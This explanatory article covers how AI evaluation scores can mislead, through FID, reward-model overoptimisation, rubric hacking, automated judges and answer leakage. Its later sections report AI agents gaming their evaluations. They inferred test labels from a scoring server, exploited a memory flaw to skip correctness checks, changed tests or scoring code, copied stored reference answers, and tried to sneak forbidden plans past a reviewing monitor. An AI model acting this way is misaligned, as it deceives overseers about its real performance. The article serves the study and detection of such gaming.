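*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect with pictures of faces. The researchers used 100 photographs of White people and 100 White faces generated by the image model StyleGAN2. Each of 124 White American adults saw 100 of these faces, half of them real, and said whether each was human or computer-generated. The participants called 65.9% of the generated faces human, but only 51.1% of the real ones.

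Participants were right 42.6% of the time overall, worse than guessing. Those who made the most mistakes about generated faces also tended to be the most confident.

To find out what misled people, the researchers had another 610 participants rate the faces on 14 features, without telling them that some were artificial. The features fall into three groups:

| Use in the verdicts | Features |
|---|---|
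| Misread | Generated faces were better proportioned, more familiar-looking and less memorable, and people took all three as signs of a real face |
| Read correctly | Generated faces were more attractive and more symmetrical, and people took both as signs of a fake; lighting also helped |
| Missed | Generated faces were more average, and also differed in image quality and expression |

The misread features influenced people more than the correctly read ones, so they judged the fake faces more real than the real ones. A classifier that used the same 14 ratings got 94% of the faces right. The ratings therefore contained enough information to identify the fakes, but people used it wrongly.

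Miller and colleagues think the generator's faces are closer to the average than real faces are, and that such faces seem familiar. This would also explain why the effect depended on race, since about 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training data were White. In data from an earlier experiment, people called 69.5% of generated White faces human, compared with 52.2% of photographs of White people. For faces of other races, the figures were nearly equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%.

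The effect doesn't extend to every generator. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* used faces of several races from a newer type of generator, a diffusion model, and its participants called real faces real more often than generated ones. Either the wider range of races or the newer generator could explain the different result. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that people didn't judge cloned voices real more often than human ones. Miller and colleagues had removed generated faces with visible flaws, as people who use such pictures online would, so their result is about selected fakes rather than everything the generator produces.

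### How real images can lose to generated ones

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers usually score image generators with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Instead of judging single pictures, it compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. Inception-v3, an older image classifier, first converts every image into 2,048 numbers, its features. The FID then compares the averages of these features and the way they vary:

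FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

Here r stands for the real images and g for the generated ones. μ is the list of average features, and Σ is a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the two sets of images have the same μ and Σ.

With a single feature, the formula becomes much simpler:

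distance = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose the feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the comparison set. A fresh sample of real images might have an average of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 2.1, so its distance is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Small differences between samples add up instead of cancelling because they are squared. If a generator's images have an average of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 1.9, their distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so they score better than the real images.

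On ImageNet, researchers usually compute FID against the training set. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for the 50,000 real images in the validation set, while *Instance Selection for GANs* (2020) reports 1.4 for real validation images at the same resolution. The real images' score therefore depends on how researchers process the data, and a generator's lead over real images is meaningful only if both scores come from the same procedure.

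Many generators now have a lower FID than the real images. Yang and colleagues also trained generators directly to reduce this distance, which brought the FID down to 0.72. They then repeated the comparison with the features of five other networks. For each network, they divided the generator's distance from the training set by the validation images' distance, so real images score 1. The last column of the table gives the average over all six networks, including Inception.

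| Images | FID | Average ratio, six networks |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| REPA-E | 1.17 | 3.04 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 3.57 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 6.87 |
| pMF-H, trained on Inception's features | 0.72 | 4.86 |
| pMF-H, trained on three networks' features | 0.77 | 1.89 |

All the generators except the original pMF-H score better than real images on FID, but none does on the average. The 17 voters in a blind comparison agreed with the average, preferring the real photographs to the images from even the most popular generator.

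### What a lead over real images can mean

A generator that beats the validation images on FID matches certain statistics of the training set more closely than a fresh sample of real images does. It could do this by fitting the metric's features, producing less varied images or memorising the training set, and each possibility requires different checks.

#### Fitting the metric's features

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *AdvFD* how far the FID can depart from what people see. They took a trained generator and searched for a single pattern of noise that would lower the FID when added to every image it produced. The noise was plainly visible, but the FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. In another experiment, they trained a generator on Inception's features. During one stretch of training, its distance from the training set fell by 29.4% when measured with those features but rose by 8.5%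 when measured with the features of CLIP, a network not used in the training.

The most useful check therefore compares images in a feature space that the developers didn't train on. Three of the six networks in Yang and colleagues' average also helped to train the best version of pMF-H, so the average partly measures how well the generator met its training goal. They report CLIP's result separately for a smaller version of the generator, after half as much extra training. The extra training on three networks reduced its CLIP ratio from 23.3 to 9.8. CLIP wasn't used in that training, so the improvement was real, but the generator's images were still almost ten times as far from the training set as real images are.

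A metric can also give images better scores because its own network was trained on them. The Inception score, an older measure, is higher for images that the Inception classifier labels with confidence. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) reports a score of 377 for ImageNet's training images and 234 for its validation images. Both sets are real, but the classifier was trained on the first. This training may also contribute to the gap between the two sets' FID scores.

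#### Reduced variation

A generator can make its images look better by avoiding unusual ones. Two further measures, precision and recall, help detect this. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in a feature space, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. If precision rises while recall falls, the generator is probably leaving out some of the variety in the real images.

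In Yang and colleagues' tests, the real validation images had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66. A generator called MAR-H beat them on FID, with 1.56, and had higher precision (0.80) but lower recall (0.62), a sign of reduced variation. The best version of pMF-H beat the real images on both precision (0.77) and recall (0.68), so reduced variation doesn't explain its lead.

The FID penalises a lack of spread, but a generator can avoid that penalty with very few different pictures. In the one-feature example, a generator that alternates between two images with values of 3 and 7 has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. These match the figures for the real images, so its distance is 0, the best possible score.

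The FID also does not reliably improve when individual images do. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) varied two settings of the image generator Stable Diffusion and found that changes which improved individual images made the FID worse.

#### Memorisation

A program that output the entire training set would have an FID of 0 against that set, although it had created nothing new. Using a different feature space wouldn't reveal the copying, since the images would match the training set there too. Comparing the program's output with a fresh set of real images would remove its advantage over the validation images, but it would still score well because its images are real.

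Finding copies requires comparing individual images. For each generated image, researchers can find the most similar training image and measure how far apart the two are. They need to do the same for real validation images, because two different photographs of the same kind of object can be very similar. If generated images are often much closer to a training image than validation images are, the generator is probably copying. The search should also allow for small changes such as cropping or mirroring, which can hide a copy from a simple pixel comparison.

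Copying can't easily explain the improvement that Yang and colleagues got from training on the distance itself, because during that stage their generators received only averages and variations of features, not real images. The earlier training did use real images, so ruling out memorisation there would still require a search for near copies.

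## Scores from reward models and automated judges

An image generator trained to lower its FID can improve its score more than it improves its pictures. The same can happen with language models, which developers often train to score highly with a reward model and test using another language model as judge. The reward model and the judge are both only proxies for human judgement.

### How a reward model learns

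To train a reward model, developers show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model computes a number r for each reply. The difference between the numbers gives the predicted probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(r(A) − r(B)) ))

The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that a person prefers the first reply. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 point makes it 73%, and a lead of 2 points makes it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log P, where P is the modeled probability of the person's actual choice. This loss is 0.31 if the chosen reply is ahead by 1 point and 1.31 if it is behind by 1 point.

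Only differences between a reward model's scores matter, so developers can put the zero anywhere. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and set the average score of the human-written reference summaries to 0. A summary with a positive score was therefore better than the average reference, according to the reward model.

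### How a policy is optimised against the score

The model that writes the replies is called the policy. The simplest way to raise its score is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n replies and the developers keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues used this reward:

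reward = r(reply) − β · log( probability under the new policy / probability under the starting policy )

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If a reply has become 20 times as likely as at the start and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points. The average of this logarithm over the new policy's replies is the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting policy.

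The penalty is there because the reward model was trained only on certain kinds of replies. If the longer reply was usually the better one in its training data, the reward model may give higher scores to longer replies in general, including ones so long that nobody wants to read them. Optimisation makes such replies more common because it favours whatever scores well.

A policy that outscores the human references on a reward model may write better summaries, or it may have learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by asking people to compare summaries. People preferred those of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the references. A policy with 6.7 billion parameters still won about 65% of comparisons after a correction for length. Its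 lead was real, but the references were a fairly weak baseline, since people gave only 23% of them the top mark for overall quality.

### Overoptimisation

Human comparisons are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the problem using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the "true" reward.

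They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the true reward followed the formula

**R = d · (a − b · d)**

where the starting policy has a reward of 0, and a and b depend on the proxy. The true reward peaks at d = a / (2b) and is back at 0 at d = a / b. The table shows an invented case with a = 1 and b = 0.1, in which the proxy score is assumed to rise by 1 point for each unit of d.

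| d | KL divergence | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The policies at d = 2 and d = 8 are equally good, but the second has four times the proxy score. At d = 10, the proxy score is at its highest, but the policy is no better than it was before optimisation.

Best-of-n sampling would never get that far in practice. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so even the best of 60,000 replies, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, only reaches a d of about 3.2. With a less reliable proxy, the true reward would peak earlier. If b = 0.25, it would peak at d = 2, which best-of-n sampling reaches with about 150 replies.

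The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b and so tolerated more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the formula fitted better with log d in place of d inside the bracket. Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the starting policy for the same gain, so a given KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods.

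#### Why the true reward falls

Random errors in the proxy explain why the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. Then

expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, replies that score 2 points above average are on average only 1 point better. But a higher score still means higher expected quality, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the link between score and quality weakens or reverses.

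Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model, in methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in such methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure quality. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well.

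#### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more training data made a proxy more robust, but they had no simple formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

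√( min( log M, K ) )

The policy can gain only by picking out better replies, and the comparisons contain limited information about which replies are better. Once K is well above log M, that information is used up, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

They tested the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. M ranged from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 99.0% for growth in proportion to log M and 80.3% for growth in proportion to √M. The evidence that more data brings diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how fast they diminish. The experiments selected or reweighted replies from a fixed policy, and the researchers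 leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

### The starting policy as a reference

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the starting policy to define reward hacking. The definition has two parts:

- The proxy must be reasonable to begin with, meaning that it correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the starting policy.

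One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true aim is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary human driving, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. When optimised for average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps to a motorway. Traffic on the motorway sped up and raised the average, while the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

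Under this definition, a policy counts as a reward hacker only if it is worse than the starting policy. In the table above, that happens only beyond d = 10. Between d = 5 and d = 10, further optimisation makes the policy worse, but it is still better than it was at the start. A policy can therefore be overoptimised without hacking its reward under this definition.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the change in true reward. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, and r as the correlation between the two rewards,

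true gain ≥ (1 / r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the starting policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward has risen by at least (1.5 − 1.2) / 0.8, or about 0.4. If χ² is 9, the bound is about −0.4, so the true reward may have fallen.

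Their remedy is to subtract a penalty based on χ² instead of the usual KL penalty. The two differ most for behaviour that the starting policy rarely shows. An output that has become 1,000 times as likely adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the average that defines the KL divergence, but 999 to the one that defines χ². They also apply the penalty to how often the policy gets into each situation and takes each action there, not only to its choice of action within a situation. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time seemed almost unchanged when judged by its individual actions, but over time it brought the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

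The table shows the true reward in three of their five settings, where higher is better. For the chatbot, a larger reward model took the place of the true reward.

| | Chatbot | Insulin treatment (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | −72.6 | −2.28 |
| Optimised without a penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −1.33 |
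| χ² penalty on situations and actions | 16.94 | −47.6 | −1.15 |

Without a penalty, all three policies hacked their reward. The new penalty clearly helped with insulin treatment, where the usual one gave no improvement over the starting policy. For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties was 0.13, which is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The results for both penalties use the best strength in each case, which the researchers could pick because they knew the true reward. Developers who have only the proxy would need another way to choose it.

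### Accuracy and usefulness of current reward models

Developers usually choose a reward model by how often it picks the better of two replies in a fixed test, but this accuracy poorly predicts how well a policy trained with it will perform. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), nine strong reward models had test scores from 49.8 to 68.5, yet the policies trained with them through reinforcement learning all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest test score led to a policy that scored 60.2, and the one with the highest led to a policy that scored 59.8.

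A more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. Many current reward models are language models that write their verdict as text, some after writing out their reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared models that reasoned first with models that gave only a verdict. They used short stories, again with a larger gold model as the reference. At every size, the models that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, the verdict-only models produced policies that reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. Training a reward model for longer could also lead to a worse policy. One version that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

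Overoptimisation still occurs. In one run with a reasoning reward model, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. Larger reward models helped, even when they were much larger than the policy.

It is less clear that verdict-only reward models lead to better stories. The gold model was also a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have shared their preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare the best stories from both kinds of training, the verdict-only stories won just 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line, which someone reading several of them would be unlikely to consider good writing.

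### Scores that add up many criteria

For questions without a single correct answer, developers now often score replies with a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the policy's reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A policy can exploit this score by getting that model to credit criteria the reply doesn't meet, or by giving a bad answer that meets the criteria.

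In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong checker, then had three leading models re-check the results. With the weak checker, all three models rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later on. In a typical rejection, the criterion required two things and the reply contained only one. With the strong checker, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

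But even the strong checker could not make up for an incomplete rubric. The three leading models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical questions when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% was on errors and other things it should avoid.

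Adding up the criteria can itself also do harm. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point criteria, one of which is to send the patient to hospital at once. An answer that omits this but meets the other nine scores 9, while an answer that includes it and meets four others scores 5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this kind of trade-off in a medical policy with 4 billion parameters. The table shows the policy's scores on the usual rubrics and on separate criteria, written by doctors, that the researchers kept out of training. A language model did the scoring in both cases.

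| | Rubric score | Score on the doctors' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum of all criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on groups of criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

If the doctors' criteria measure the true reward, the policy in the second row meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. When told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case. The policy in the last row got credit for a group of related criteria only if it met all of them and avoided a failure specified for that group, such as delaying urgent care. This rule recovered part of the loss, but the policy still did worse on the doctors' criteria than before training. The effect also depends on the subject, since judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy to the original for creative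 writing.

#### What a divergence between two judges can show

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* could detect the problem because it had a second score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

In reward hacking, the bias term grows while true quality stays the same or falls. Nobody can observe the terms separately, but a second judge with different biases can help. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) re-scores the policy with a stronger judge from another model family every 20 training steps. It points out that a fixed bias, such as general leniency, shifts all of a judge's scores up or down together, so it can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise.

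A growing gap is better evidence than a single difference in scores, but it still doesn't prove which judge is right, because many biases have effects that change during training. If replies get longer, for example, a judge biased against length will lower its scores even if the replies are improving. People would have to read some of the replies to decide which judge is right.

### Win rates under an automated judge

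In AlpacaEval, the chatbot test from the first section, the judge strongly favoured the reference model's detailed replies over its concise ones. Dubois and colleagues correct for length by fitting a formula to the judge's past verdicts:

P(win) = logistic( model term + length term + instruction term )

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. The length term grows with the difference in length between the two replies, but levels off when the difference is large. The instruction term accounts for some instructions suiting one model better than the other. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to 0 and recalculate the win rate. If two models are equally good but one writes longer replies, its length term might be 0.6, which gives it a win rate of 65%. Setting the term to 0 changes the win rate to 50%.

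The correction changed the reference model's win rate from 22.9% to 41.9% for concise replies and from 64.3% to 51.6% for detailed ones. Claude 3 Opus, which wrote fairly short replies, went from 29.0% to 40.4%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98. The remaining gap for concise replies could mean that they really were slightly worse, or that the correction is incomplete. The correction removes only the effect of length, so a model can still gain from other features that the judge overrates, such as lists.

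Correcting a judge for known biases doesn't protect it against deliberate deception. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model", a program that answers every instruction with the same irrelevant text. They designed the text to mislead the judge, a version of GPT-4. The null model got a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified chatbot at the time. The same approach worked on two other tests with automated judges.

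Anyone who read a single reply would have seen that it was useless, so a high win rate doesn't guarantee even minimal quality when somebody has optimised the replies against the judge. The judge is now old, and the experiment can't show how susceptible current judges are to the same text.

### How well judges track experts

Judges are more reliable with honest replies, and in some fields they are almost as reliable as experts. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with human experts in 66% of comparisons, 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. If its errors are independent of theirs, the grader is correct about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for a single expert. That is too unreliable for judging a single piece of work but can be enough for an average over many tasks. A model that was better than the professionals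 on 70% of tasks would win about 60% of the grader's comparisons. But averaging doesn't remove a systematic preference, such as one for a certain style.

An automated judge can match experts simply because the experts disagree with each other. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.54 between automated and expert scores on business cases, close to the agreement among the experts. By the square-root rule for noisy ratings, a perfect judge could reach about √0.54, or 0.73. The experts also rated 96% of the automated grading as acceptable or mainly acceptable, but accepting a score is easier than arriving at the same one independently. The study claims only that the automated scores point in the same direction as the experts' scores, which is enough for a rough ranking of models.

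Judges are more promising for grading factual criteria. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses criteria such as whether a computed value is within a set tolerance or whether a required field is present. Experts agreed almost unanimously on such criteria, so a judge's errors are easy to identify. Raw agreement can still mislead, because the experts passed 65.8% of the criteria, and a judge that passed everything would therefore agree with them 65.8% of the time.

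Judges do much worse at predicting what people like. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences about advertising in chatbot replies, letting people choose one of two versions or a tie. In its two sets of results, the best of eight judges matched people's choices 48% and 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. A majority vote of all eight did no better, which suggests they made many of the same mistakes. A small model further trained on preferences reached 51% and 56%.

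The most capable general model isn't always the best judge in a specialised field. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) had three legal experts rate the sentencing factors that a model had extracted from 200 Chinese cases, and compared their ratings with those of three language models. The correlation between the experts' ratings and those of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, came closest to the correlation among the experts themselves. GPT-4o did worse, possibly because it had seen less Chinese legal text in training.

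## Methods that obtain the answers they are scored on

Leakage occurs when information about the answers reaches a method by a route the evaluators did not intend. It makes scores misleading even if the answer key is perfect, because a method that has the answers can outscore almost any reference without being good at the task. Leakage differs from exploiting a judge's errors, which a policy can do without ever seeing a correct answer.

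### How answers leak

The best-known way this happens is through training data, because the internet text used to train language models can include published test questions and their answers. Suppose a model would solve 60% of a 1,000-question test without having seen any answers, but its training data contained 200 of the questions with answers. If it remembers all 200, it scores 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%, and beats a reference model that scores 65% without having seen any answers. Scoring the two groups of questions separately would reveal the cause, since the model gets 100% on the questions it has seen and 60% on the others, but outsiders rarely know which questions were in the training data.

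Tuning on the test score leaks less information at a time. Suppose developers train 100 versions of a model that differ only in their random seed. Each has a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent. On a test of 1,000 questions, their scores vary with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the best of the 100 scores about 83% on average. That looks like a modest, believable lead over a reference that scores 80%, but it disappears on new questions. Anyone with a record of how many versions the developers tried could see why.

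The way researchers build a dataset can also give away the answers. Suppose they collect ten solutions to each mathematics problem and test whether a method can tell which are correct. The method can do well by approving the solutions that reach the most common final answer. Its scores will stay high on new problems as long as researchers collect the solutions in the same way. They can expose the shortcut by testing the method on data built differently, or by checking how well a program does when it gets only the suspected clue.

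Finally, an agent (a model that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line) may find the answer during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that this can happen even with a test newer than the model, since the solution may be online or in a file left in the test environment. The agent then solves a few tasks surprisingly easily, and the transcript of its actions usually shows how.

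### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a study in which AI agents used several of these routes. The agents had to invent better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Their score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), with the ceiling at 1.

The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. On the main dataset, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each with its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction. They proposed methods, wrote code, trained students and shared their findings in a forum. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces. To score a method, each copy sent its student's predictions to a separate server that returned the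 PGR, with no limit on the number of submissions.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. That is a very large lead, but the agents also worked many more hours. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112 hours.

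Several of the agents' methods were sensible attempts at the problem. One kept only half of the training examples, favouring those whose weak labels matched how the student already grouped similar texts, and got a PGR of 0.75. Another estimated which kinds of examples the supervisor tends to get wrong, used the student's own predictions to help correct the labels, and repeated this after retraining. It got 0.78.

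#### How the agents cheated

Other attempts raised the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. It skipped the supervisor and told the student to choose that answer.
- On code, where the student had to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs to find out. They also worked out which solutions came from the same language model, since some models were right more often than others.
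- Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest student and used it to train the next one.
- Some inferred the correct labels of a few test examples from the scores that the server returned.

Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the datasets resistant to cheating, but they predicted none of this. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours.

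Recovering a few labels has little effect by itself. Five labels on a test of 1,000 questions add at most 0.5 points of accuracy, or 0.05 of PGR if the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 10 points. Seed selection and dataset shortcuts can add much more.

Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries, so the cheating does not invalidate the results. Disqualifying entries deals only with the cheating they noticed, and the effect of honest selection remains because the agents could check as many ideas as they liked against the data that produced the 0.97. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set in effect became a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods.

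#### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The better evidence comes from data that played no part in the search. The researchers took two methods that the agents had developed on the chat data and applied them to mathematics and code. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice as good as the best method tuned by people on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were poor for code.

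The best method scored 0.94 on a different task. Lucky seeds or labels recovered from the chat data could not have produced that score, so the method must contain a real improvement. However, the researchers retuned its settings for the new datasets, which may have raised the scores somewhat.

A trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system gained only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. If they are right, nobody has yet reported a trial of the 0.97 method at that scale. They suspect that their way of asking Sonnet 4 for its opinions was too crude, and a single trial can't settle whether the idea itself fails on larger models.

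Wen and colleagues also warn against relying on out-of-distribution tests, the usual check for shortcuts, which use a different kind of question from the training data. Their mathematics dataset had a test made of competition problems, and their code dataset had one made of harder tasks. Methods that exploited patterns in the data passed these tests too, probably because the process that produced the candidate answers was much the same and left the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several kinds of data and then testing on an entirely new dataset.

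#### The follow-up in August 2026

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, closed some of the loopholes. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of fault, such as deception and flattery, out of small models. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and they never saw the test questions. A monitoring model had to approve their code before each run. The researchers also kept one benchmark for each fault secret from the agents, and on all ten, the method with the highest ordinary score beat the untrained model.

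Another monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, the training data copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight, the agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewing model. Some cases are counted twice. Only the resubmissions ever worked, and only one of them reached the top three for its fault.

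The reported scores are still somewhat too high because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. The agents outscored 28 human safety researchers, who had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The 2.4% counts only the cases the monitor found, among agents that made little effort to hide. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

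### Programs that seem faster than the reference

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The reference was PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Each kernel had to match the PyTorch version's output and was scored on how many times faster it ran. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speed-ups "as high as 10—100x".

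An outside user then looked at some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. Sakana confirmed this and apologised in a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a flaw of this type in KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel tasks. A kernel that computed nothing could pass because the checker read the reference's answer, which was already in memory, and in effect compared it with itself. Such a kernel would also run very fast because it does no work.

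Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025), reports that an improved system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. Without the tasks the researchers considered contaminated, the average was 1.49 times. Some of the fake speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times, and a single false result of 100 times adds about 0.5 to a plain average over 200 tasks.

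Some of the lost speed-up may have had causes other than cheating. Lange and colleagues note that about 40 of KernelBench's 250 tasks have known problems, including inefficient reference programs that a kernel could easily beat without cheating. On their own, stricter benchmark, which checks kernels with varied inputs, the system still outperformed PyTorch by up to 2.5 times, a much smaller lead than originally claimed.

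### Agents that reach a stored answer

In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a more direct form of leakage. Agents had tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code, or by gaining access to "an existing implementation or answer that's used to check their work" (quoted by NIST, the US standards agency). An agent that submits this answer matches the reference perfectly. If the task also rewards speed, the agent can beat the reference by skipping the computation.

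METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of agent transcripts, contains a similar case. The agent had to make a training script run faster while still producing almost the same model as the original script. It submitted the reference model as its own, so the distance between the two models was zero, which would normally be the best possible result.

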